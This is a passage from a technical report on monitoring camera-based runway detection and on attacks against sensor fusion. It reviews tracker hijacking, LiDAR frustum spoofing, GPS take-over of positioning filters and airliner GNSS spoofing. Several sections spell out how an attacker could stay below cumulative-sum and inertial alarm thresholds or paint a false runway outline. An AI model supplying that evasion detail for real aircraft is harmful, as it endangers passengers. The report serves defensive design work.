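When satellite navigation fails at an airport without an ILS, the monitor still has the camera's own earlier frames. A temporal consistency check tests whether successive camera outputs fit one physically possible motion. There are three versions:

- A persistence test checks whether the network keeps finding the runway from frame to frame, in about the place where the last frames suggest it should be.
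- A flight-dynamics test checks whether an aircraft could fly the path that the successive poses imply.
- An inertial test checks whether that path matches the motion that the inertial unit measured.

All three respond only to changes in the camera's error, so an error that stays the same from the first frame to the last does not trigger them.

### Persistence tests

Object trackers in self-driving cars already test for persistence. They ignore a new object until the network has detected it in several frames, and they keep an established object for a while after the detections stop. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used recommended settings of 6 frames to accept an object and 60 to drop it, at 30 frames per second. At these settings, an attacker who simply hides an object from the network must succeed in 60 frames in a row.

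The same paper describes a much easier attack, called tracker hijacking. The tracker predicts where each object will appear next from its estimated position and velocity, then matches the prediction to the nearest detection. The attacker erases the real detection and creates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same object. The tracker then calculates a false velocity from the shift. When the attack stops, the prediction has moved so far from the real object that the two no longer match. The false track can last another two seconds, and the real object stays missing until the network has detected it in six more frames.

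Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips, which they picked by hand from a random sample of 100. Fooling three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25 percent of the time. They altered the video digitally and did not test a printed patch on a road. But the weakness is in the tracking logic, so a runway tracker that predicts and matches in this way would share it. At 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 140 m in the two seconds that a false track can survive.

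*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) proposed a stricter comparison. The method estimates how each part of the picture moved between an earlier frame and the current one, and uses that motion to build an artificial version of the current frame. It runs the network on both versions and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. An attacker's tuned pixel changes tend to lose their effect in the artificial frame. The method detected more than 95 percent of attacked frames and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds per check. At 20 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, so only checks at the faster end of that range would keep up.

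Stronger attacks on object detection were harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues scored their attack detector by how often it ranked an attacked frame as more suspicious than a clean one. With the largest pixel changes they tried, the score was 83.5 percent using one earlier frame and about 95 percent using five. In the main experiments, the attacker calculated the changes for each frame separately, which makes disagreement between frames likely. The detection rate hardly fell when the attacker tried to fool the artificial frames too, but the method depends on the false pattern behaving differently from the rest of the picture.

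### What an aircraft can do in one frame

Suppose an aircraft approaches at 70 m/s with a camera that takes 20 frames per second. It moves 3.5 m forward between frames. To move sideways, it has to bank, and a bank angle $\phi$ gives a sideways acceleration of about $g\tan\phi$. Its sideways movement in time $t$ is therefore at most

$$\Delta y = v_y t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\tan\phi\;t^2$$

where $v_y$ is the sideways velocity it already has. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, allow up to 10 degrees of bank in their definition of a normal approach. At that angle, the second term adds only 2 mm in one frame, and an aircraft with no sideways velocity needs at least 3.4 seconds to move 10 m. A sudden 10 m jump in the camera's offset is physically impossible.

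The monitor still has to distinguish the jump from camera noise. If each frame has a random lateral error of 2 m, as in the earlier example, the difference between two frames has a standard deviation of 2.8 m. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold must be 12.5 m, so the test misses a 10 m jump about four times in five. Comparing the average of ten frames with the average of the next ten lowers the threshold to about 4 m. The monitor then detects the jump almost every time, but half a second later.

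A slow drift is much harder to catch. At 0.2 m/s, the false offset grows by 1 cm per frame and reaches 10 m after 50 seconds, while the aircraft flies 3.5 km. This motion is not unusual, since an aircraft could reach that sideways velocity by banking 0.6 degrees for two seconds.

The autopilot makes the drift even less visible in the camera data. If the camera falsely shows the aircraft drifting right, the autopilot steers left to cancel the drift. The offset measured by the camera then stays near zero while the aircraft moves left at 0.2 m/s. The approach would appear steady in a flight-dynamics test that uses only the camera's output.

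Dario and colleagues include checks for inconsistency over time in their list of possible monitors for runway detection, but in their experiment they judged each runway image separately. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found a bias toward short evaluations. Such tests could easily miss an attack that takes 50 seconds to become dangerous.

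### Adding up small residuals

A single-frame test discards every residual below its threshold, even if hundreds in a row point the same way. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use the form

$$S_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b\right)$$

where $r_k$ is the residual in frame $k$ and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum falls back toward zero when the residuals are smaller than $b$ and grows when they are persistently larger. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

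A version that keeps the sign of the residual, with one sum for each side, is easier to calculate. Suppose the camera's error is 2 m, independent from frame to frame, and the monitor compares it with a perfect reference. With $b = 1$ m, a threshold of about 21 m gives one false alarm per 100,000 frames on average. A 150-second approach has 3,000 frames, so about 3 percent of approaches would have a false alarm, which is all that Thys and colleagues allow. The table compares this version's average time to an alarm with that of a single-frame test with the same false-alarm rate.

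| Constant false offset | Single-frame test | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 50 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 m | 19 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 2 m | 2.7 minutes | 1 second |
| 4 m | 6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 m | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

The cumulative sum is far better at detecting small offsets but slightly slower for large ones. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alarm for a 2 m offset by only about a quarter of a second.

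The larger drawback comes from ordinary errors that persist. The table is calculated on the assumption that camera noise averages out, but the drone flights at Septfonds showed a bias that changed with distance. A harmless bias of 1 m would trigger this test in about 7 seconds. To tolerate a harmless bias of 2 m, the designer would have to raise $b$ to 3 m, and an attacker's offset would then have to reach 4 m for the test to detect it within about a second.

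### Predicting motion from physical laws

The residual also depends on how the monitor predicts the next measurement. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system because its motion follows physical laws. Quinonez and colleagues built their monitor on such laws, using 12 equations that relate a small drone's rotor speeds to its position, velocity and rotation. They estimated unknown quantities, such as rotor thrust, from recorded flights. In operation, the software predicts each measurement from the previous state and the motor commands, then feeds the residuals into the cumulative sum.

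In one test, the team added a false offset to the drone's satellite position, and the monitor raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. In another, they fed false images to a model car that used a camera to follow a line, and the monitor detected the resulting 0.5 m bias after 0.1 seconds. The monitor was also faster than an earlier design that added up residuals over fixed 3-second windows, because resetting the total at the end of each window can hide a weak attack. But both attacks began abruptly, and the team injected them through software, so the results show little about a slow drift or a physical attack on the lens.

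Quinonez and colleagues also calculated the most an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. An attacker who knows the monitor's settings can raise the sum to exactly $\tau$ and then keep each residual at $b$. In the runway example, this allows one false measurement nearly 22 m from the prediction, followed by an error of 1 m in every frame. Adding a limit on the residual in any single frame would block the initial jump.

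The continuing 1 m error matters more if the camera contributes to the prediction. If a simple filter moves its estimate by a tenth of each residual, the attacker can shift the estimate by 10 cm per frame, or 2 m/s, and reach 10 m in five seconds. A similar gradual takeover can happen, more slowly, when a vehicle fuses several sensors. If the prediction comes from a reference that the camera never corrects, the false offset cannot build up this way, and the error stays near 1 m plus the reference's own error.

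### Would inertial data reveal the drift?

In principle, an inertial unit can reveal the 0.2 m/s drift because it measures the aircraft's real movement to the left while the camera shows none. With a perfect inertial unit, the cumulative-sum test above would raise an alarm in roughly eight seconds, before the false offset reached 2 m.

A real inertial unit has a velocity error, and an error of even 0.05 m/s would set off the same test after about 26 seconds with no attack. The designer therefore has to allow for a difference that grows with time, and this allowance can hide the attack.

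Waiting longer does not solve the problem. After $t$ seconds, the attack has created a difference of $0.2t$ meters, and a velocity error with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ has created one of typical size $\sigma_v t$, so the ratio between them stays constant. The velocity error also lasts for the whole approach, so 3,000 frames provide only one independent test of velocity. The table gives the chance of detecting the drift for two false-alarm rates, assuming that averaging has removed most of the camera noise.

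| Inertial velocity error | Chance of an alarm, with false alarms on 3% of approaches | Chance of an alarm, with false alarms on 1 in 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.05 m/s | 97% | 34% |
| 0.1 m/s | 43% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 m/s | 4% | 0.003% |

An error of 0.05 to 0.1 m/s is plausible shortly after a genuine satellite correction. Without such corrections, a good airliner inertial unit typically drifts about one nautical mile per hour, or 0.5 m/s, which is more than twice the attacker's drift. The inertial test would then be almost useless against this attack.

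The monitor also needs the runway's direction to calculate sideways velocity. If the stored bearing is wrong by 0.05 degrees, an aircraft flying straight along the runway at 70 m/s appears to move sideways at 0.06 m/s. An error of 2.6 m at one end of a 3 km runway is enough to cause this bearing error. Combined with an inertial error of 0.05 m/s, the bearing error lowers the 97 percent in the table to about 64 percent.

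A monitor that predicts the aircraft's path from its heading and airspeed must account for wind. In a 5 m/s crosswind, the aircraft must point about 4 degrees into the wind to stay on the centerline. A change of 0.2 m/s in the crosswind requires a heading change of only 0.16 degrees, so the autopilot's response to the false drift looks like a routine wind correction. If the wind estimate is uncertain by 1 m/s, such a monitor cannot detect the drift. Inertial velocity avoids this problem because it describes movement over the ground, regardless of wind.

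The inertial test still limits when the attacker can start. To create a 10 m error in the last 15 seconds, the attacker would have to increase the false offset at 0.67 m/s. That is more than 13 times an inertial velocity error of 0.05 m/s, so the monitor would almost certainly detect it. To avoid detection, the attacker has to start early, increase the offset slowly, and control the camera's output throughout.

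### Objects that move in the wrong way

A monitor can also check whether an object moves as its type should. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to classify road objects using only the size, shape and movement of their detection boxes. Their system, PercepGuard, raises an alarm when this classification differs from the camera network's. For example, if a patch makes the camera network label a car as a person, the second network can still identify the car from how its box moves.

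PercepGuard raised false alarms on about 5 percent of normal objects and detected more than 99 percent of attacks not designed to evade it. When the attacker designed patches to fool both networks, detection fell to 86 percent for the largest patches. It fell to 42 percent when the attacker could alter more than half the picture. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised detection to 99 percent for the patches and 97 percent for the larger alterations. The improvement is probably real, but Man and colleagues measured the lower figures on real driving video and the higher ones in a simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the speed data. An attacker who also controlled the speed sensor and the laser scanner reduced detection to 73 percent.

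The system detected 43 of 45 attacks in tests on real vehicles, where a monitor or projector displayed the false images. The two attacks it missed made a vehicle look like a person while both vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour. That is a normal walking speed, so the movement was consistent with the false label.

Later work has made such attacks harder. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that evading their monitor requires changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues combine several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect a false label. These defenses are useful on roads, where a car and a pedestrian move differently. A runway, a taxiway and a painted outline are all fixed to the ground, so a monitor cannot use movement to tell which one the camera has found.

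### Markings that move with the ground

The main objection to motion checks is that altered markings on the ground move through the image exactly as a real runway does. If someone paints a full-size runway outline 10 m to one side of the real one, and the network follows it throughout the approach, the detections persist and the camera's offset is wrong by the same 10 m in every frame. The calculated velocity is therefore correct and agrees with flight dynamics and the inertial unit, so the attack adds nothing to a cumulative sum of velocity residuals.

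Man and colleagues make a similar objection to Xiao and colleagues' method, arguing that a patch designed to work in every frame can keep apparent motion consistent. They are more optimistic about their own system because a fixed patch has to move with the object that carries it, and because detection boxes became less stable when they displayed the patches on real vehicles. The first reason does not help a runway monitor, since the attacker wants the markings to move with the ground. The second might help if the markings make the corners jump between frames, but there is no obvious reason why a clean, complete outline would cause that.

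Many false markings cause an error that changes with distance. The clearest example is the undersized outline described earlier, which makes the aircraft appear to approach 17 percent too fast. At 70 m/s, the camera measures 58 m more progress over five seconds than the inertial unit does. Even an inertial velocity error of 0.5 m/s would account for only 2.5 m of that difference, so this check works well without satellite navigation.

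An outline at a slight angle to the real runway also creates a false velocity. If the angle is 0.5 degrees, an aircraft following the outline moves sideways at 0.6 m/s relative to the surveyed runway. The inertial unit can measure this sideways motion if the stored bearing is accurate and the unit has had a recent correction.

Changes in the false offset during the approach can also expose attacks on the lens or the digital image if the attacker does not adjust them for distance. In the earlier example, moving only the near corners by 55 pixels caused a false offset of 10 m at 1 km from the threshold. The same shift causes an offset of only 4.4 m at 500 m. The aircraft flies the 500 m between these points in about seven seconds, so the camera shows a false sideways movement of 0.8 m/s. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* studied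 a related attack, in which a projector creates false objects in a camera's image. Its defense checks for a projected ghost that overlaps a detected object and uses consistency over time to reduce false alarms. At the setting where false alarms and missed detections were equally common, the rate of each was at most 5 percent.

Changes in viewing angle help less. A flat picture that imitates a raised object looks right only from certain directions, but a normal descent keeps the direction almost constant. If the aircraft aims 300 m beyond the threshold on a 3-degree path, it sees the threshold 3.2 degrees below the horizon from 6 km away and 4.8 degrees below from 500 m. Most of the change comes in the last kilometer before the threshold, which the aircraft covers in about 14 seconds.

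A parallel outline of the right size avoids all these errors. It might still be detected if the network first found the real runway and later switched to the false one, because the camera would then show a sideways movement that the inertial unit did not measure. But at 6 km, two outlines 10 m apart are less than two pixels apart in the camera that Bougacha and colleagues assume, so ordinary error could hide the switch. If the network follows the false outline from the start, this sideways movement never appears.

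## Sensor fusion under attack: the evidence from self-driving cars

If the network follows a false runway outline from the start, another sensor is needed to expose the error. Most of the evidence on attacks against cameras combined with other sensors comes from self-driving cars. Their designers use sensor fusion mainly for accuracy, but many researchers have also recommended it as a defense, reasoning that an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once. Experiments published since 2020 have found several ways to bypass this defense.

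The cars in these experiments carry LiDAR, which measures distance by sending out laser pulses in many directions and timing their reflections. The measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024). Most of the LiDAR models listed in that paper, *Navigating Threats*, reach between 100 and 300 m. A camera adds the color and fine detail that LiDAR lacks, but a single image does not directly show distance. Designers who combine the two sensors assume that at least one of them will usually be right.

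### Where the data are combined

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, distinguish three levels at which a car can combine its sensors:

- In data-level fusion, the software uses information from one sensor to add to or select the other sensor's data before it looks for objects.
- In feature-level fusion, separate networks turn the image and the LiDAR points into lists of numbers called features, and a further network detects objects from the combined list.
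- In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own complete detection system, and the software merges the finished results.

The fusion level determines how far a false input spreads. Some data-level designs use the camera to find objects and then examine only the LiDAR points in those directions. If an attacker hides a car from the camera, the software never examines the LiDAR points from that car, even though they are correct.

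In feature-level fusion, the false input mixes with the correct one. Cheng and colleagues show this with a simplified network layer. Let $a_j$ be the image features, $b_j$ the LiDAR features, and $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ their weights. The fused features are

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_j v_{ij}\,b_j$$

If an attack changes the image feature $a_1$ by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\,\Delta$$

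Every fused feature that gives $a_1$ any weight is now wrong, although the LiDAR data have not changed. Weighted blending similarly passed on part of a camera bias in the earlier two-source example. Here, however, training sets the weights and a real network has many layers, so a designer cannot easily calculate how much of an attack will reach the output. Training might make the network discount an image that conflicts with the LiDAR, but the design does not guarantee it.

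Decision-level fusion keeps the two results separate until the end, so a monitor can compare them. Which attacks work depends on the merging rule. If the car accepts any object that either sensor reports, an attacker can create a false object by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real one. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the reverse is true. As in the earlier two-source example, a conflict would not show which sensor to trust.

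### Attacks through the less important sensor

Cheng and colleagues tested whether false camera images could mislead six fusion models that rely mainly on LiDAR, which would seem to make the camera a poor target. In one of the models, adding the camera to the LiDAR-only version raised detection accuracy only from 0.692 to 0.699, on a scale from 0 to 1. All six models used data-level or feature-level fusion.

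They first added a printed pattern, or patch, about 1 m square to the back of a vehicle in recorded driving scenes. Although the LiDAR data still showed the vehicle, the models' average confidence that it was there fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that the researchers required for a valid detection. All six models were vulnerable, and their detection of other objects hardly changed.

Results were more uneven for a patch on the road surface, which measured 2 by 2.5 m and lay 7 m in front of a stationary car. Two models failed to detect many nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and their overall accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The accuracy of the other four changed by less than 2 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image network. Both vulnerable models used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, while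 most of the resistant ones used an older design that processes mainly small neighborhoods. When they rebuilt one of the vulnerable models with the older design, the sensitive parts of the image shrank mostly to the objects themselves. The choice of image network could matter in the same way on an airfield, where an attacker may find it easier to place something beside the runway than on it.

Both attacks weakened with distance. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 m, cut one model's accuracy by more than half at distances of 7 to 9 m, but by only 9 percent at 9.5 m and almost nothing at 10 m. On a vehicle, a 0.5 by 0.5 m patch reduced the detection score by 79 percent at 5 m and by 4 percent at 15 m. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels the patch covers.

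Cheng and colleagues also printed the road patch, photographed it with three pedestrians standing nearby, and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in recorded data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but the LiDAR data came from the original recording, and no car drove toward the patch. The attack also requires complete knowledge of the model. They did not test decision-level fusion, which the main open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, used at the time.

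### False data that agree across sensors

The best evidence for fusion comes from a study of LiDAR spoofing, which uses a laser to add false points to the LiDAR's point cloud. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested five algorithms that combine camera and LiDAR and three that use LiDAR alone. They first tried a naive attack, which places the false points without regard to the camera image. It succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against some of the fusion algorithms, because nothing in the image matched the false points.

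They then placed the false points in the same direction as a real vehicle but at a different distance. A detection in a single image gives the direction to an object but leaves its distance uncertain, so the real vehicle could lie anywhere in a region that widens away from the camera, called a frustum. The researchers named the attack after this region because false points anywhere inside it are consistent with the image. All eight algorithms were significantly vulnerable. Depending on the algorithm and the placement, the car detected a vehicle that did not exist, missed one that did, or put a real vehicle in the wrong place.

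This attacker needs to know only the target vehicle's approximate position, and doesn't need access to the camera or knowledge of the algorithm. Hallyburton and colleagues report that the attack evades existing defenses against LiDAR spoofing. One defense they consider, LIFE, includes a check that compares camera and LiDAR detections in the front view, where a false distance along the line of sight makes little difference. Nearly all of the study's more than 75 million attack scenarios were simulated. The researchers used real hardware to show that the attack is feasible, but they note that engineering limits have so far allowed only modest success in creating false objects with real lasers.

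The frustum attack exploits a general limit of cross-checks, which can only compare sensors on quantities they both measure. Even when two sensors measure the same quantity, one physical object can cause false readings in both.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that changing the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, can interfere with both sensors at once. The shape affects both the image and the laser reflections, so the attack needs no electronics or timing. The researchers tested three types of object against the fusion algorithms in Apollo and Autoware, using 100 real driving scenes for each type. The algorithms failed to detect the altered objects more than 91 percent of the time. Objects designed to fool one algorithm also fooled another about 75 percent of the time on average, so keeping an algorithm secret gives only partial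 protection.

Their physical tests were more limited. A vehicle's LiDAR failed to detect a full-size printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup that tested both sensors together, the object escaped detection at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The results are strong evidence that a single cause can make a camera and a LiDAR fail together, but weaker evidence about real collisions, since nobody tested a moving full-size car with both sensors running.

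### When the correct sensor becomes the outlier

The attacks so far concern objects around the car. Fusion that estimates the car's own position is closer to the aircraft's problem. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether satellite spoofing alone could defeat this kind of fusion. Their main target was Apollo's positioning system, which combines satellite navigation, an inertial unit and LiDAR scans matched to a stored map, and has a reported accuracy of 5.4 cm.

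The system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the position from inertial data and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. For a single coordinate, the correction is

$$\hat{x} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $x$ is the predicted position, $z$ the measured one, $P$ the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the measurement. The less certain the prediction, the more the measurement moves it. To guard against bad measurements, the filter treats one as an outlier if

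$$\frac{(z - x)^2}{P + R} > 3.84$$

which is the residual test from earlier with a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations. It then discards the measurement or reduces its effect.

This test is weak because it compares each measurement with the filter's own prediction, which already reflects earlier measurements from every sensor. Suppose the prediction and the LiDAR position each have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The test then rejects a LiDAR position that differs from the prediction by more than 14 cm. If false satellite positions have moved the prediction by 20 cm, a correct LiDAR position fails the test. The false positions can still pass if each differs only modestly from the last prediction.

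Shen and colleagues observed this and called it the take-over effect. They first searched for the largest error that spoofing could cause in ten seconds, using a four-minute recording from a real car. In 76 percent of the ten-second periods, fusion kept the error below the 0.9 m needed to push the car off a local road. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the error stayed below 8 cm. But in 14 percent of the periods from the real recording, it exceeded 2 m, growing exponentially while the filter rejected the LiDAR input. The weak periods tended to occur when both the filter's estimate and the LiDAR software's match to the map were uncertain.

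An attacker can wait for a period when the filter is vulnerable. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that does this on six recordings of real driving. In attacks lasting up to two minutes, it pushed the car's path off the road at least 97 percent of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91 percent of the time, usually within about half a minute. These rates assume the best attack settings for the recordings. When the researchers chose the settings beforehand from separate trials, as a real attacker would have to, the average rates fell to 84 percent for leaving the road and 81 percent for entering the oncoming lane. The attacker also has to follow the car closely and track its position. Because the tests used recorded sensor data, they measure how the filter responds, not how often someone could carry out the whole attack in traffic.

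### Lane markings as an independent check

The car in this attack may drift across lane markings that are in full view. Shen and colleagues explain that such cars use their perception system only to find obstacles and rely on the positioning system to detect when the car is leaving the road. In one proposed defense, lane-detection software measures the car's distance from the markings, and a monitor compares it with the distance that the map and the fused position imply.

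Suppose lane detection has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the fused position has one of 5.4 cm. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, 1 in 100,000 comparisons, the threshold is about 50 cm, and a single comparison catches a shift of 85 cm at least 99.9 percent of the time. That is just below the 90 cm that takes the car off a local road. The car would also have little time to stop or correct its path. In the recordings where the error grew beyond 3 m, it increased by at least 30 percent per second, and at that rate it takes about two seconds to grow from 50 to 90 cm.

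This defense uses the camera to expose a false satellite position, the reverse of checking an aircraft's camera against satellite navigation. It works only if the lane measurement is left out of the fused position until the two are compared. It checks sideways position but not distance along the road. An attacker might also attack the lane detection. The review by Khan and colleagues includes three studies that mislead it by altering markings or tampering with a network's training data.

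### The state of the research in 2026

Only seven of the 48 studies in that review examine attacks on fused sensors, and several of those, including *Fusion is Not Enough* and *Drift with Devil*, attack one sensor at a time. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. Sixteen count as proposing some form of fusion as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they study. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of fusion research partly to cost, since a coordinated attack needs precise timing and several kinds of equipment. Commercial fusion software is also rarely open to outside researchers, and the usual driving simulators do not model lasers and sensor interference well.

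More recent attacks affect more sensors. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and others in which specially made objects interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together and bypass the checks between them. Radar had been an obvious choice for a third sensor, so this weakens the argument that adding another sensor aimed at the same object will solve the problem. Another study, from 2025, disrupts a LiDAR with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser.

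Khan and colleagues also ran a simulation that they present as a successful attack on fusion, but it may show only that false LiDAR points can mislead a LiDAR detector. They added a pedestrian to a camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. However, the detector they name, PointPillars, is one of the LiDAR-only algorithms in Hallyburton and colleagues' study. If they used the standard version, the false pedestrian in the image had no influence on the result.

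Progress on defenses is less clear. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false reflections harder to produce, according to Guesmi and Shafique. Varying the timing does not protect against a misleading physical object. Building a fusion model that withstands every attack on a single sensor is an open research question, according to Cheng and colleagues. The systems in the four main experiments were all public by 2023, so the measured success rates may not apply to the cars now on the road.

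### What carries over to an aircraft

The attack success rates cannot be applied to a landing system, because they measure how often a particular network failed to detect a vehicle or a particular filter let a car leave its lane, and a landing system has different sensors, software and output. The way false data spread through fusion carries over much better, because the calculation is the same in any vehicle. If a landing system blends the camera with other sources without testing whether they agree, a false input will move the result. The Apollo results suggest that even a system with such a test may reject the correct source if it compares each source only with the blended estimate. An aircraft should therefore compare its sources with one another before blending them.

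Printed patterns are a much smaller threat at the distances where an approach begins. The 3 by 5 m road patch worked at 9 m, but it would have to measure about 330 by 550 m to look as large from 1 km. A camera with a narrower field of view would reduce that size, but the pattern would still be very large. False runway outlines avoid this limitation because they are as large as the runway itself. They mislead the network by resembling a runway, so they don't need a finely tuned pattern.

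An attack that takes half a minute fits easily into a 150-second approach. An aircraft tolerates larger sideways errors than a car, since the alert limit for landing is around 10 m, but an error of 0.9 m growing exponentially at 30 percent per second would reach that limit in about nine seconds. Whether an aircraft's filter would behave this way is unknown. An airliner's inertial unit is far more precise than a car's, so the filter can give more weight to its predictions, which should make a take-over harder. A designer could test this by running a similar attack on recorded approaches.

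**Surveyed runways.** Much of the car research is about hiding objects, which is less of a threat to an aircraft looking for a runway. A car has no map of where the next pedestrian will be, but an aircraft has a database of runway locations. If the camera fails to find the runway, the system can detect the fault and stop using the camera. A false location is more dangerous, so the frustum attack, which can move an object without a visible conflict, is more relevant than the disappearing traffic cone. The runway's known size also helps detect a false location. In the earlier example, a camera 1 km away could use the runway's corners to estimate the distance to within a few meters, which would reveal a 50 m error in a range sensor. This check fails if the outline itself is false. Stored data don't always prevent an attack either, since the Apollo system had a detailed map and still followed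 the spoofed signal.

One object can mislead both a car's camera and its LiDAR because both observe it, but repainting a runway cannot affect a satellite navigation or ILS receiver. An airliner's usual instruments are therefore better suited to exposing a false scene than a second sensor pointed at the runway would be, although someone could attack those instruments by radio. A drone flying at 70 m/s with a car-type LiDAR that has a range of 300 m could detect the runway threshold only in the last four seconds before reaching it, though the LiDAR could measure height above the ground from farther out.

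The self-driving systems in these studies must resolve a conflict between sensors without a driver, and they can often do so by stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it may be able to climb away, and a trained crew may notice a false approach in clear weather. The limits described earlier still apply in fog and on drones, so the designer cannot rely on human judgment to make up for poor fusion.

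**Attacker access.** Anyone can put an object on a public road or follow a car, but airports fence and inspect their runways, and nobody can tail an airliner at close range. A spoofer would have to track it from the ground, with the accuracy problems described earlier. Cao and Cheng and their colleagues also assumed full knowledge of the algorithms, which is realistic for open-source driving systems but less so for a manufacturer's private landing software. However, a runway stays in one place and every arriving aircraft flies nearly the same path toward it, so an attacker can prepare for months and try again on the next approach. Certified software also tends to change slowly, so anyone who obtained a copy could use it for a long time.

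## Attacks that corrupt several sources at once

An attacker with months to prepare may be able to reach more than the camera. A common-mode attack corrupts several sources so that they agree on a false value, or so that a monitor cannot compare them. There are three routes to it:

- Shared input: one false signal feeds several aircraft systems, which then go wrong together.
- Coordinated falsification: someone falsifies separate sources by the same amount.
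- Jamming with deception: someone misleads the camera while jamming removes the reference source that would have exposed the error.

Airliners already encounter shared false inputs in service, because many of their systems depend on one satellite receiver.

### How false satellite data spreads through an airliner

In *GNSS RFI*, a set of Boeing slides, Murphy (2026) traces the satellite receiver's output to the inertial system, the autopilot, the flight management system, the displays, the terrain warning system and the transponder that reports the aircraft's position. Some of these systems compare satellite data with other sensors, but engineers designed those comparisons for signal failures, and according to Murphy their effectiveness against spoofing has not been quantified. Other systems do little or no checking, so the aircraft can follow false guidance without warning the crew.

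Timing has especially weak protection, since many functions, including data links with the ground, use satellite time without checking it. This matters for a camera monitor, which has to compare readings from the same moment. At 70 m/s, a timing error of 0.1 seconds between a camera frame and a satellite position shifts the comparison by 7 m along the runway. A designer can avoid this by timing both with an internal clock that satellite time cannot reset.

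The flight management system calculates the position on the map display, normally from inertial and satellite data, plus radio beacons when they are in range. Some designs give satellite data priority, according to IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a briefing from the international pilots' federation. These designs can adopt a false satellite position even while the inertial and radio positions are correct. Bombardier's *Global Navigation Satellite System spoofing* explains that a jammed receiver marks its data invalid, but the flight management system goes on using a spoofed position as valid.

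A false position can also disrupt an aircraft's use of the radio beacons that might expose it. Ryan reports in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* that the FAA's 2026 guide to interference with satellite navigation lists automatic beacon tuning among the functions at risk. The flight management system uses the aircraft's estimated position to choose which beacons to tune, so a large error could make it select ones that are out of range. The beacons still work, and the crew can tune them by hand.

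Terrain warning systems detect terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's satellite-derived position with a terrain database. A false position may trigger a climb command over flat ground or prevent a warning about a real mountain. IFALPA adds that a pilot who has received false warnings may disregard a genuine one later. Pilots could lose trust in a camera cross-check in the same way if it raised an alarm every time the satellite position was wrong.

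The FAA guide's list also includes synthetic vision. A false position shifts the whole scene that synthetic vision draws, so a monitor that compares the camera image with that scene is in effect comparing the camera with the satellite receiver. Even if the map, the terrain display and the drawn runway all agree, they may all depend on the same position measurement.

A standalone inertial unit does not use the satellite position, while a hybrid unit uses it to correct drift. Honeywell, which makes inertial systems, says that a false satellite position does not affect its newer hybrid units at first, and that the crew gets some indication as the satellite position and the unit's position diverge. Eventually, though, the false position affects the position the hybrid unit calculates.

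AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024) quotes the crew of a Gulfstream G650, a business jet with hybrid inertial units, about a departure from Tel Aviv in October 2023. Air traffic control provided an independent check that worked by radioing the crew that they were off course. Within a few minutes, the flight management, inertial and GPS positions were all unreliable, and the navigation system placed the aircraft 225 nautical miles south of its actual position.

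Instruments that remain usable when the satellite position is false include standalone inertial units, both types of altimeter, and the receivers for the ILS and ground beacons. Murphy describes the other radio receivers as independent but notes that someone could attack them too. The radar altimeter still measures height correctly, but the monitor must not use the false position to look up the ground elevation.

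The other systems may not recover when the aircraft leaves the affected area. The opening of the FAA guide, which appears in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), warns that spoofing effects can start late and continue after the false signal has stopped. IFALPA says they may carry over to the aircraft's next flight. A monitor should therefore confirm the satellite position against an independent source before using it again as a reference for the camera.

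### How often satellite interference happens

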